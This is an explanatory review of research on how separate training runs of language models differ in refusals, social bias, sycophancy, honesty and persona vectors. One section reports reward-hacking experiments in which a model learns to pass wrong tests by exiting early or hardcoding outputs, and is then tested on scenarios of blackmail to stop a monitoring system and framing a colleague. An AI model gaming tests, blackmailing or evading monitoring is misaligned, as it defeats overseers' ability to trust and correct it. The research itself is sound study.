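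Kim and colleagues used such differences to lower the loss. They trained several models with 300 million weights that differed only in their random seed, then averaged their predictions. Averaging three models gave a lower loss than the 3.43 they estimated for a single model of unlimited size. They estimated that the loss would fall to 3.34 as they added ever more models. Averaging identical models would not have lowered the loss. Varying only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit. The models were trained on a small data set repeated up to 16 times, and ordinary pretraining might produce less variety.

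All these tests have correct answers, and training pushes every run toward them. The runs Fehlauer and colleagues compared agreed most on tokens that were easy to predict from the text. But the pretraining data contains no single answer to whether a model should help with a borderline request, so runs with nearly identical benchmark scores could differ more in what they refuse than in what they can do.

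## Do separate pretraining runs refuse different requests?

Separate pretraining runs do refuse different requests, at least among small models. Chang and colleagues gave 75 separately pretrained models the same safety training and compared which harmful requests each one still answered. Earlier studies of refusal varied less than a whole pretraining run. Some varied the fine-tuning seed, and Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining data in *Similar Models Learn Differently*.

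### 150 models from 75 runs

The base models came from *DataDecide*, a public collection of 1,050 models that Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained on 25 data sets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds each. They wanted to know whether results from small models can predict which data will produce the best larger model. Models of the same size differ only in their data and their seed, so each data set counts as a recipe. The seed sets the starting weights and the data order. Only the billion-weight models have three complete runs for every recipe, because Magnusson and colleagues stopped the second and third runs early at the other sizes. For some recipes, the accuracy of the billion-weight models had a standard deviation of up to 2 points across seeds.

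Chang and colleagues post-trained all 75 of these billion-weight base models twice each, using the public data and settings of an open model, OLMo 2 1B. They applied supervised fine-tuning on about 866,000 examples, of which 110,800 concerned safety, and then preference optimization. They left out the recipe's reinforcement learning stage, which adds no safety data. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

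Each of the 150 finished models answered each of 6,226 prompts 20 times. The main results concern 3,212 harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training. Another 1,240 prompts were plainly harmful, and 1,774 were harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse by mistake. WildGuard, a judge model, labeled each answer as a refusal or not.

Asking 20 times was necessary because a single answer is weak evidence about a model. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four released models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful requests, using 20 combinations of sampling seed and temperature. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, the models switched between refusing and complying across those combinations for about a quarter of the requests.

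### Which requests, and how often

The first column of figures below gives the average correlation between two models' refusal profiles, after Spearman's correction for sampling noise. The other two columns show roughly how many percentage points apart two such models typically are on a single request and in their average refusal rate. These are estimates calculated from the variances that Chang and colleagues published. The single-request estimates use the variance for one recipe and leave out the difference in average refusal rate.

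| What differs between the two models | Correlation of profiles | Typical gap on one request | Typical gap in average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Pretraining run as well | 0.811 | 21 | 4.8 |
| Recipe as well | 0.779 | 23 | 6.9 |

Two post-trainings of one base model refuse nearly the same requests. If the two models instead come from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the typical gap between them on a single request more than triples. Changing the data as well adds very little. The run's effect on the refusal profile was 5.4 times as large as the recipe's, although Chang and colleagues had predicted that the recipe's would be at least as large.

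The variance in the average refusal rate divides differently, with 49 percent due to the recipe, 32 percent to the pretraining run and 19 percent to the post-training seed.

Both results can hold because differences on single requests largely cancel in an average, as they do in benchmark scores. Suppose one run refuses four requests 90, 60, 40 and 10 percent of the time, and another refuses them 70, 80, 20 and 30 percent of the time. They differ by 20 points on every request, yet both average 50 percent. Data that makes a model refuse every request slightly more often raises the average but leaves the correlation unchanged. In these models, the data mostly affected how often a model failed to refuse, and the run mostly affected which requests it failed to refuse.

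What determines how often a model refuses is much less certain than what determines which requests it refuses. The 95 percent intervals for the three shares are 12 to 70 percent for the recipe, 16 to 59 for the run and 11 to 37 for the post-training seed, so the run could easily matter more than the recipe. When Chang and colleagues used a second judge model, Qwen3Guard, the recipe's share fell to 23 percent and the run's rose to 49. On harmless requests, the run accounted for 72 percent and the recipe for 12, with intervals that don't overlap, so how often a model refuses harmless requests seems to depend mainly on the run.

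In all 25 recipes, two post-trainings of the same pretraining run were more alike in which requests they refused than two separate runs were. Correlations ranged from 0.966 to 0.994 between two post-trainings of one run, and from 0.716 to 0.857 between two runs of one recipe. The pattern also held for other kinds of request, although separate runs agreed somewhat more on those. Two runs of one recipe correlated at 0.890 on plainly harmful requests and 0.867 on harmless ones.

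Pretraining data can noticeably affect which requests a model refuses. One recipe kept only the 3 percent of documents that a classifier rated most educational. Its models correlated with those of other recipes at 0.647, compared with 0.794 between its own runs. Most of the 25 recipes draw heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and several are different filterings of the same collection. More unusual data might have produced more gaps between recipes.

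In one respect, even a correlation of 0.811 overstates how similar two runs are, because some requests are hard for every model to refuse and others are easy. Part of the test set combines 300 harmful requests with 91 ways of presenting them. For each model, Chang and colleagues estimated how hard each request and each presentation was to refuse, then subtracted both estimates from its results. The remainders correlated at 0.946 between two post-trainings of one run, but at only 0.421 between two runs of the same recipe and 0.365 between runs of different recipes.

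Complete reversals were nevertheless rare. Two models from separate runs of the same recipe reversed on roughly seven requests, or about 0.2 percent, with one model answering at least 90 percent of the time and the other at most 10 percent. Separate runs mostly have the same weaknesses to different degrees. On the tenth of requests that a model most often failed to refuse, a model from another run of its recipe failed only about 7 percent less often.

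### Repeating a run from its own seed

A new seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, so either might explain why runs differ. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the released models twice more from its original seed. They confirmed that the starting weights were identical and that the data came in the same order. Only the hardware, some software versions and the rounding of sums on the GPUs could differ.

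The reruns did not reproduce the original model's refusals. The refusal profiles of the original and its two reruns correlated at 0.844 on average across the three pairs. That is only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds of this recipe, and far below the 0.985 for two post-trainings of one run. On harmless requests, the reruns agreed slightly less than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851), so it is doubtful that sharing a seed makes refusals more similar.

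In short test runs, two runs with the same seed, code and settings, on the same machine, had different weights after a single training step. The difference was a few millionths of the size of the weights, and it grew to about 2 percent by step 100. At the end of full pretraining, the reruns' weights were about 94 percent as far from the original run's weights as those of a run with a different seed. This fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that a minimal change to one starting weight is enough to make image classifiers turn out differently.

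Different hardware was not the main cause. The two reruns, which used the same kind of GPU and the same software, correlated at 0.851, while the first rerun and the original correlated at 0.839. The uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero.

One further run combined the starting weights of one released model with the data order of another, and a second run did the reverse. Refusal profiles correlated at 0.822 when two runs shared only their starting weights, 0.822 when they shared only the data order, and 0.823 when they shared neither. Nothing suggests that starting weights or data order affect which requests a model refuses, though with so few pretraining runs, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

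A developer who likes how one run behaves therefore has to keep its weights, because the seed alone isn't enough to recreate the run unless the training software makes every sum reproducible, as DeepSeek's does.

### Judging a recipe by one model

The refusal profile is distinctive enough to identify a run. Chang and colleagues took one post-trained model from each of the 75 runs as a reference, then matched each of the other 75 models to the reference with the most similar profile. Every match was correct, and 98 percent were correct when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. Recognizing the recipe was much harder. When the references included no model from the same run, they identified the right recipe for 24 of 50 models, compared with the two expected from guessing.

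This is a problem for anyone who compares recipes using one model each. For every pair of recipes, Chang and colleagues picked one model from each and checked which failed to refuse more often. In 23.4 percent of these comparisons, the result was the opposite of what they got by averaging all six models per recipe. Some of those recipes had nearly equal averages, but even among recipes at least 2 points apart, 14.8 percent of the comparisons were reversed.

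This happens because one model's rate estimates its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 points, nearly as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation of the recipes' averages. Post-training one base model four times reduces the error only to 2.93 points, whereas post-training two base models once each reduces it to 2.43, and three to 1.99. By the same formula, reducing the error to 1 point would take 12 pretraining runs per recipe.

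Other kinds of fine-tuning can add noise too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two released models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on ordinary instructions that contained no safety questions. They repeated each setup with five seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning always made the models comply more often, but the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, the smaller model fulfilled 73 percent of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82 percent with another.

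Random sampling of answers contributed to that range, but with 440 requests it would typically explain at most half of it. Fraser and colleagues compared average rates and started every fine-tuning run from the same finished model, so their result isn't evidence about pretraining. But it shows that a developer can't assume the post-training seed is harmless just because it hardly changed the refusal profiles in Chang and colleagues' models.

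### How far the result extends

Chang and colleagues' models are all tiny by current standards. For one recipe, they compared runs at three sizes. Two runs correlated at 0.784 with 150 million weights, 0.770 with 300 million and 0.814 with a billion, while two post-trainings of the same run correlated above 0.98 at every size. They had predicted that the effect of the run would shrink steadily as models grew, but the results at the two smaller sizes were too close to tell apart. With the second judge, the effect was larger at a billion weights than at 150 million. These results therefore give no trend that could be extended to the models people use. Compute is the main obstacle to testing larger models, since each of Madaan and colleagues' ten 7B runs took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

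The judge's errors are a more immediate weakness. Two of the study's authors checked a sample of its labels and found that only about half of the answers it labeled as failures to refuse really were. Correcting for this lowers the average failure rate on the main set of requests from 52.8 to 27.8 percent. The errors could also inflate the correlation between two post-trainings of one run, because their answers are very similar and the judge may mislabel both.

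To test for this, the two authors labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote each answer or how the judge had labeled it. By their labels, two post-trainings of one run correlated at 0.635 and two different runs at 0.479. Both figures are low because there were only three answers per prompt and no correction for noise. The gap of 0.156 has a wide interval (0.036 to 0.294) and is smaller than the gap of 0.203 from the judge's labels on the same answers.

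Both labelers were authors on the study, and one had registered its predictions. When the two disagreed, the final label matched that author's about twice as often as the other's. But each author's labels, taken alone, also showed a gap between runs, of 0.144 and 0.124. The run very likely does have an effect, although the size of that effect is less certain than it appears from the main figures.

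The most important limit is that refusals also depended on the safety data. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public sources and post-trained the three base models again. Within the new set of models, the pretraining run mattered as much as before. Two post-trainings of the same run correlated at 0.966, and models from different runs correlated at 0.788. But across the two sets of safety data, models from the same run correlated at only 0.558, and models from different runs at 0.470.

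Changing the safety data therefore had a larger effect on which requests a model refused than changing the pretraining run did. Most of the drop in correlation came from one group of test prompts, whose source had also supplied part of the original safety data. On the other group, models from the same run still correlated at 0.821 across the two sets of safety data. Over all the prompts, each of the 12 models with the new safety data still most resembled a model from its own run, though sometimes by a tiny margin. With 50 prompts, the match succeeded only 14 percent of the time. The finding that the run determines where a model fails to refuse thus applies to models with the same post-training.

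Chang and colleagues also tried to predict a run's refusal pattern from measurements of its base model, but the predictions fell short of the thresholds they had set in advance. With their methods, a developer would have to post-train each candidate to learn what it refuses. At this size, post-training a model takes much less compute than pretraining it, about 30 GPU-hours compared with roughly 745.

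## Do biases, honesty and sycophancy differ between runs?

After refusal, social bias is the trait researchers have measured best across pretraining runs. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the ten PolyPythias runs of the 410-million-weight model. Their main test, CrowS-Pairs, contains 1,677 pairs of sentences such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". For each pair, they checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability, after adjusting for length. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which this was the stereotypical sentence, so a model with no overall preference scores 50 percent. They scored 2,106 examples from a second test, StereoSet, the same way.

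At the end of pretraining, the ten runs had similar overall bias scores. They averaged 51.3 percent on CrowS-Pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.21 points between runs, and 58.3 percent on StereoSet, with a standard deviation of 0.84. But on the CrowS-Pairs sentences about physical appearance, scores ranged from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Yahia and colleagues conclude that overall scores can hide larger differences within particular types of bias.

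### Could chance explain the 19-point range?

Only 72 pairs concern physical appearance, so the 19.44-point gap is a difference of 14 pairs. One run preferred the stereotype in 33 of the 72 pairs and another in 47. The test uses no sampled answers and no judge, so the small number of pairs is the main source of noise. A run that leaned toward the stereotype on these pairs might not do so on 72 new ones.

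If the runs had no real difference in bias and the result for each pair were a weighted coin toss, an average score of 57.1 percent would mean that chance alone produced a standard deviation between runs of √(0.571 × 0.429/72), or 5.83 points. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for other types of bias.

| Type of bias | Pairs | Average score | Lowest and highest run | Standard deviation between runs | Standard deviation from coin tosses |
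|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 72 | 57.1% | 45.8–65.3% | 5.91 | 5.83 |
| Disability | 65 | 72.3% | 64.6–76.9% | 3.91 | 5.55 |
| Age | 91 | 43.5% | 37.4–48.4% | 3.85 | 5.20 |
| Religion | 111 | 38.0% | 35.1–40.5% | 1.74 | 4.61 |
| Gender | 320 | 58.5% | 56.9–61.3% | 1.31 | 2.75 |
| Race or color | 508 | 48.8% | 45.3–52.0% | 2.25 | 2.22 |
| All pairs | 1,677 | 51.3% | 48.8–52.8% | 1.21 | 1.22 |

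If such coin tosses decided the answers in ten runs, the highest and lowest scores would differ by 18 points on average, so a range of 19.44 would be unremarkable. A leftover category has an even wider range of 27 points, but it contains only 11 pairs, so that is a difference of three pairs.

But coin tosses exaggerate the effect of chance, because all ten runs judge the same sentence pairs and probably agree on many of them. Across the ten types of bias, the variance between runs averages about half of what coin tosses would give. This is the variance to expect if the runs have no real differences in bias and agree on individual pairs about as often as the PolyPythias runs agreed on multiple-choice questions (kappa of about 0.5). In that case, chance would produce an average range of about 13 points for physical appearance, and a range of 19.44 or more about 3 percent of the time. With ten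 types of bias, about a quarter of such studies would have at least one result that unlikely.

The evidence for a real difference in bias about physical appearance is therefore weak. The figures for race are just as unusual, and they come from 508 pairs. A better test would split the pairs about one type of bias in half and check whether runs that score high on one half also score high on the other.

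### Two failed runs and eight healthy ones

The ten runs include seeds 3 and 4, the two whose training went wrong. They have the lowest overall scores on CrowS-Pairs, 50.1 and 48.8 percent, and seed 4 also has the lowest score on StereoSet. Stereotypes are partly patterns of words occurring together, and these two models probably learned fewer of those patterns because they learned the language less well. Their low scores therefore probably don't make them fairer in any useful sense. Without these two runs, the standard deviation falls from 1.21 to 0.73 points on CrowS-Pairs and from 0.84 to 0.58 on StereoSet. Both lower values are within what chance would produce.

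If healthy runs differed in a general tendency to stereotype, those that scored high on one test should also score high on the other. Among the eight healthy runs, the correlation between the two tests is −0.57. With so few runs this could be chance, but it gives no sign of a shared trait. Yahia and colleagues also found that the ranking of the runs kept changing during training, and they consider choosing a seed an unreliable way to reduce bias. On these figures, there may be little real difference in overall bias between the healthy runs.

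The training data seems to matter more. Yahia and colleagues also tested one DataDecide model with a billion weights for each of the 25 data recipes, and the CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0 to 59.8 percent. The lowest score came from the recipe that kept only the 3 percent of documents rated most educational, a recipe that also stood out in Chang and colleagues' study of refusal. The same collection without that filter gave 59.2 percent. With one run per recipe, some of this variation is chance, but a gap of 7 points is large compared with the differences between the healthy 410M runs. For physical appearance, however, the scores spanned 15.3 points across the 25 recipes, less than across the ten seeds, which is another reason to suspect noise.

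The runs may still have different stereotypes, just as separate runs refused different requests. If kappa is about 0.5, two runs disagree on roughly a quarter of the pairs.

### Gender bias

Van der Wal and colleagues used three tests to measure gender bias in all five sizes of PolyPythias models. One checks whether the model makes pronouns agree with the gender of the person they refer to, another uses the gender pairs from CrowS-Pairs, and the third measures how often the model prefers male words to female ones. Scores varied a lot between seeds. They attribute this to unreliable tests, which have too few items or badly written ones, and doubt that the runs really differ in bias. The CrowS-Pairs results for the 410M models fit this view, since the gender scores of the ten runs were within 4.4 points of each other.

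The best evidence that pretraining runs can differ in a social bias comes from a 2021 paper, *The MultiBERTs*, which tested 25 pretraining runs of BERT on sentences that mention one of 60 occupations and contain a pronoun. A small classifier on top of BERT predicted whom the pronoun referred to. The bias score is the correlation between the model's gender preference for each occupation and the share of women in that occupation in US labor statistics. It ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds, while accuracy on the same sentences hardly varied (62.6 ± 1.2 percent).

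The comparison with shuffled runs showed that most of the spread in bias came from pretraining. The researchers then trained the classifier 25 more times for each of five pretraining seeds. Four of the seeds were closer together than they had first appeared, but seed 1 remained different. Its average bias was 0.57, compared with 0.37 for seed 0, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.009). This *p*-value is too low because the researchers singled out seed 1 for looking unusual, but the result for all 25 seeds doesn't depend on that choice.

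A change to the data had an effect of similar size. The researchers continued pretraining each model for 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. This lowered the average bias from 0.42 to 0.26, and most seeds improved.

It is unclear why BERT runs differed in gender bias while the 410M runs hardly did. The tests measure different things, and one of them adds a trained classifier. BERT is also small, and few developers now build assistants on models of its kind, so the result shows that runs can differ in bias but not how common such differences are.

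### Honesty: no comparison of pretraining runs

A limited search found no study that used the same truthfulness test on several pretraining runs of one recipe, although one may exist. The multiple-choice tasks that van der Wal and colleagues used to compare their runs cover science, logic, everyday physics and similar subjects.

Some papers report truthfulness "across seeds" without comparing separate pretraining runs. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives truthfulness scores of 66, 69 and 67 percent for three seeds. These scores come from repeated evaluations of an already trained model on 100 questions, so the differences between them reflect noise in the test.

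The obvious test would be *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions on which models often repeat popular misconceptions. For a model that answers half of them truthfully, the standard error is 1.7 points. Two runs would have to differ by about 4.8 points to pass the usual significance threshold, or by about 3.4 if they agreed on individual answers with a kappa of 0.5. The test would often detect a difference as large as the typical gap in average refusal rate between Chang and colleagues' runs, but not a difference of one point, which is common on tests of ability. The public DataDecide models would suit this comparison.

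Until someone does this, we can only guess from how runs differ in other ways. Runs of one recipe have similar average scores on knowledge tests, so they should also know the correct answer to a similar share of honesty questions. They might vary more in whether they admit not knowing an answer or make one up, as they do in refusal. Pretraining text contains examples of both behaviors, just as it contains examples of people granting and refusing borderline requests. TruthfulQA alone would be a poor test of whether runs differ in admitting ignorance, because it mostly measures whether answers are true.

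### Sycophancy: many models, one run of each

The search also found no comparison of sycophancy across pretraining seeds. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports almost perfect agreement across three seeds and concludes that random initialization hardly matters. But it repeated only the evaluation, using two finished models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose weights were the same every time.

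The largest study of how sycophancy develops has the same gap, because it includes only one training run of each recipe. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, where a lineage is the path from the start of pretraining to a released model. In one example, a narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the model's first answer themselves, for instance that the narrator was wrong. The user then says it was acceptable, and the researchers measure how much more likely the model is to switch its answer than after a neutral remark. Huang and Cai state that their error margins cover variation between test questions but not between training runs.

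Their results do show that assistants built from one base model can give in on different questions. In the peanut example, the chance that Hermes-3 would switch rose from 12 to 94 percent when the user gave an opinion. For Meta's own assistant, built from the same Llama base model, the chance rose only from 49 to 60 percent. But the two companies used different data and methods, so this is a difference between training recipes. Chang and colleagues found something similar for refusal when they replaced the safety data.

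Whether the pretraining run matters may depend on the kind of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages for two kinds. In the first, the prompt contains someone's claim about the answer, such as "I think the answer is B", and the model moves toward it. All the base models did this, and all gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. In the second, the model gives in when the user objects to its answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answer, while every post-trained model gave in more often than its base model.

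The base models came from four developers with different recipes, and all of them deferred to claims in the prompt. Separate runs of a single recipe would therefore very likely do so too, differing, if at all, in how strongly they defer and on which questions. Models mostly start giving in to objections during post-training, so post-training runs are the most natural place to look for chance variation in that behavior. The pretraining run could still matter indirectly, as it does for refusal, which also depends heavily on post-training.

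### Repeated runs of post-training

Some of the clearest results on repeated post-training come from experiments that deliberately produce bad behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model began giving harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It can also arise from reward hacking, in which a model learns to get the reward without doing the task.

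Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose test cases were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code, and the prompt hinted at both tricks. They repeated the training four or five times in each condition.

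They then tested every model for misalignment in situations unrelated to programming tests. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. An automated auditor also held 101 conversations with each model, and a judge model rated these on eight kinds of bad behavior. The overall score is the average of the ten results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

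Some runs never learned to cheat, and their misalignment did not rise. The runs that did learn cheated almost every time by the end of training, but their misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Part of this range is probably noise from the tests, but the range still suggests that runs can behave the same way on their training task and differ elsewhere, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification.

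In another condition, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable and useful to developers. They hoped that a model that saw nothing wrong with cheating would not become misaligned by learning to cheat. Instead, these models became more misaligned. After the same reinforcement learning, the four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and even the lowest score was above the highest from the five runs without the documents.

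Their main chart pools the test results from all the runs in a condition, which can make the averages look more certain than they are, so they also gave each run a single score and compared the runs directly. Nine runs can be divided into a group of four and a group of five in 126 ways, and only the actual division gives a difference in averages this large. The *p*-value is therefore 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest possible with so few runs. The effect of the documents is very unlikely to be due to chance differences between runs.

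Ordinary fine-tuning can also produce different results from the same data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that models fine-tuned with some random seeds showed almost none of certain cognitive biases, while models fine-tuned with other seeds scored much higher on them.

### Why these results don't answer the question about pretraining

Jose and Stastny started all their runs from the same released model, so any effect of chance on its pretraining was the same in every run. They repeated only the lower level of the nested design. The variation they measured is real, but the variation between pretraining runs could be smaller or much larger.

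A researcher who had repeated only the post-training of Chang and colleagues' models would have wrongly concluded that chance hardly affects which requests a model refuses.

A developer could also mistake variation between reinforcement learning runs for a difference between base models. Scores across five runs ranged from 0.25 to 0.36, so the standard deviation is probably about 0.05. If a developer trained one such model from each of two base models and the scores differed by 0.05, reinforcement learning alone could easily explain the gap. The developer would need about 21 reinforcement learning runs from each base model to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size between them.

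The starting weights can also affect how a model responds to post-training. After a model was trained on about 200 million tokens of the synthetic documents, the same reinforcement learning produced more misalignment. This was a deliberate change, and nobody knows whether the accidental differences between two pretraining runs would have a comparable effect.

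## When does a trait form inside a model, and does it take the same form in every run?

Most of the differences described so far appeared in finished models, which is too late for a developer who wants to stop unpromising runs early. One way to look for differences earlier is to examine a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model processes text. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream, which we can treat as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A persona vector is a direction in this space, and activations lie further along it when the text shows a particular trait, such as sycophancy.

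### Extracting a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed the method in 2025 for finished assistants, which they instructed to behave in a certain way. Base models don't reliably follow instructions. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, therefore had the model continue a text about a character called Alex. For sycophancy, the procedure is as follows:

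1. Write a description of Alex that calls the trait up (he drops any opinion as soon as someone disagrees) and one that suppresses it (he changes his mind only when someone persuades him).
2. After each description, add the start of a situation, such as a friend asking Alex whether a business idea is brilliant, and let the model continue. Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations give 100 combinations.
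3. Have a judge model score every continuation from 0 to 100, and keep only coherent ones that show the intended behavior.
4. Average the activations at one layer over the tokens the model wrote, separately for the two kinds of continuation.
5. Subtract the second average from the first.

The persona vector is *v* = *h̄*₊ − *h̄*₋, the average with the trait minus the average without it. The subtraction largely cancels out whatever the two sets of continuations have in common, such as the topic and the name Alex. If the averages were (4, 1, 7) with the trait and (1, 1, 3) without it, the persona vector would be (3, 0, 4).

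To check that the direction has something to do with the trait, the researchers steer with it. While the model writes, they replace the activation *h* at the chosen layer with

*h* + *c* × *μ* × *v*/‖*v*‖,

where ‖*v*‖ is the length of the persona vector, *μ* is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, and *c* sets the strength. In the example, ‖*v*‖ is 5. With *c* = 0.5 and *μ* = 20, steering adds (6, 0, 8) to the activation. Including *μ* keeps the strength comparable between checkpoints, since activations vary a lot in length during pretraining. The result is the rise in the judge's trait score on 20 new, neutral situations.

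### Four personas in one training run

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens. The first usable vectors appeared within 0.22 percent of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. At 21 billion tokens, the researchers gave the model a sentence about Alex having to deal with business competitors. Without steering, the model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could, but with the evil vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them.

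Random directions of the same length and vectors built from the same continuations with shuffled labels had almost no effect. The real vectors raised the trait score 3 to 10 times as much. The traits may form before 0.22 percent, but the method couldn't detect them earlier because it needs a model that can write coherent text about Alex, and the earliest checkpoints couldn't.

The personas appeared at different times. Evil was near full strength almost as soon as the researchers could extract it, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest that evil characters are common online and easy to imitate, whereas humor takes more skill with language.

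The results were broadly similar for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. But its earliest public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4 percent of training, which is too late to confirm the 0.22 percent figure. Humor was also easier to steer in Apertus than in OLMo-3, and the late arrival of humor may be specific to one model.

An early vector is not yet the final one. The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is the cosine similarity,

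cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*)/(‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖),

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The earliest usable vectors had a similarity of about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. That is still well above chance, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. The similarity then rose steadily, with the largest changes early on, and even the early vectors could steer the finished model.

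The content of the personas also shifted a little. As training went on, the evil continuations contained more sadism in both models, and the sycophantic ones avoided awkward truths less often in OLMo-3 but not in Apertus. A sycophancy vector from an early checkpoint may therefore represent a somewhat different kind of sycophancy than one from the end of training.

The vector also depends on the prompts used to extract it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil vector from the finished OLMo-3 base model in three ways, using descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The similarity between any two of the three vectors was below 0.5, though each could steer the model in all three formats. Replacing the judge model changed the vector much less, with similarities of at least 0.93. A comparison between two checkpoints or two runs may therefore mostly reflect the prompts unless they are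 exactly the same for both.

### A capacity is not a forecast

These results show that a model can express a trait from very early in training, but not that measuring it early predicts which of several runs will end up with more of it. The finished OLMo-3 base model has a working evil vector, yet without steering its continuations averaged 1.6 out of 100 for evil. Ten runs could develop a usable sycophancy vector at the same point in training and still end up giving in to users at very different rates. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had one run of each model, so they could not test this.

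Testing whether an early checkpoint predicts a trait's final level requires several runs of one recipe. The tester measures the trait in every run at an early checkpoint and again at the end, then correlates the two sets of scores. With ten runs, the correlation has to exceed 0.63 to pass the usual significance threshold. Noise in the scores lowers the measured correlation, an effect that Spearman's correction undoes. If only half the variance between runs is real at each checkpoint and the rest is noise, even a perfect early indicator would give a correlation of about 0.5, and a study with ten runs would usually miss it.

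The closest thing to such a test comes from Yahia and colleagues, who tracked social bias through training in several models. In OLMo 2 1B, the bias scores rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82 percent of pretraining, and changed little overall after that. In a separate run from the same starting weights, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the model preferred the stereotypical sentence in 46.1 percent of the CrowS-Pairs examples before training and in 55.9 percent after 10,000 steps, about half a percent of the way through pretraining.

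The likely reason is that a language model learns early which words tend to occur together, stereotyped pairings included. Yahia and colleagues measured such pairings in samples of the training text with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [*P*(*u*, *v*)/(*P*(*u*) × *P*(*v*))]

If two words appear near each other four times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is 2. For each test example, the researchers subtracted the PMI of the anti-stereotypical wording from that of the stereotypical one. They then tested whether the model favored the stereotypical wording more when this difference was larger, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. It did not before training. From step 2,000 onward, the link was consistently significant in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B.

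This explains why runs of one recipe, which all train on the same text, acquire bias at about the same time, but not why one run would end up more biased than another. In the ten Pythia 410M runs, the scores rose together early on and then leveled off, but the order of the runs kept changing. Yahia and colleagues show this in a chart but give no correlation between early and final scores, so we don't know exactly how well an early score predicts the final one.

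It is probably low, because the final overall scores of the eight healthy runs differed by no more than chance would produce, which leaves little to predict. A single run also fluctuates about as much as those runs differ. The Pythia 1B model's CrowS-Pairs score moved between 54.1 and 56.2 percent over its last seven tested checkpoints, from step 102,000 to step 143,000. The standard deviation was 0.9 points, compared with 0.73 points between the eight finished 410M runs. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but it suggests that which run looks least biased depends partly on which checkpoint is tested. Averaging each run's score over several neighboring checkpoints would remove some of this noise.

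Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict accuracy and Chang and colleagues tried to predict refusal, without doing much better, but neither study tried persona vectors. Researchers could use the PolyPythias checkpoints to test them across seeds, although models that small may not write well enough for the extraction to work.

### Where separate runs store the same thing

It would be convenient to build a persona vector on one run and apply it to all the other candidates. That works only if the runs use the same directions for the same things, and there is a simple reason to doubt it. Suppose a layer multiplies the activation *h* by its weights *W*. Rotating the activation by a rotation *R*, and the weights to match, gives

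(*WR*ᵀ)(*Rh*) = *Wh*,

because *R*ᵀ*R* leaves everything unchanged. The two networks produce the same output from different internal numbers. In two dimensions, one run might store sycophancy as "right" and another as "up". Adding the first run's vector to the second would push its activations to the right, which could mean something unrelated there. Training scores only the output, so it gives no strong reason for two runs to settle on the same rotation, although some parts of a real network, such as its normalization steps, complicate this argument.

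*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine runs of Pythia-70m, which has 512 numbers in its residual stream. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one run's activations. This small network breaks each activation into features and rebuilds it from them. McCann scored the reconstructions by explained variance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average activation. On the other runs' activations, the autoencoder scored below zero at every site from the third layer onward.

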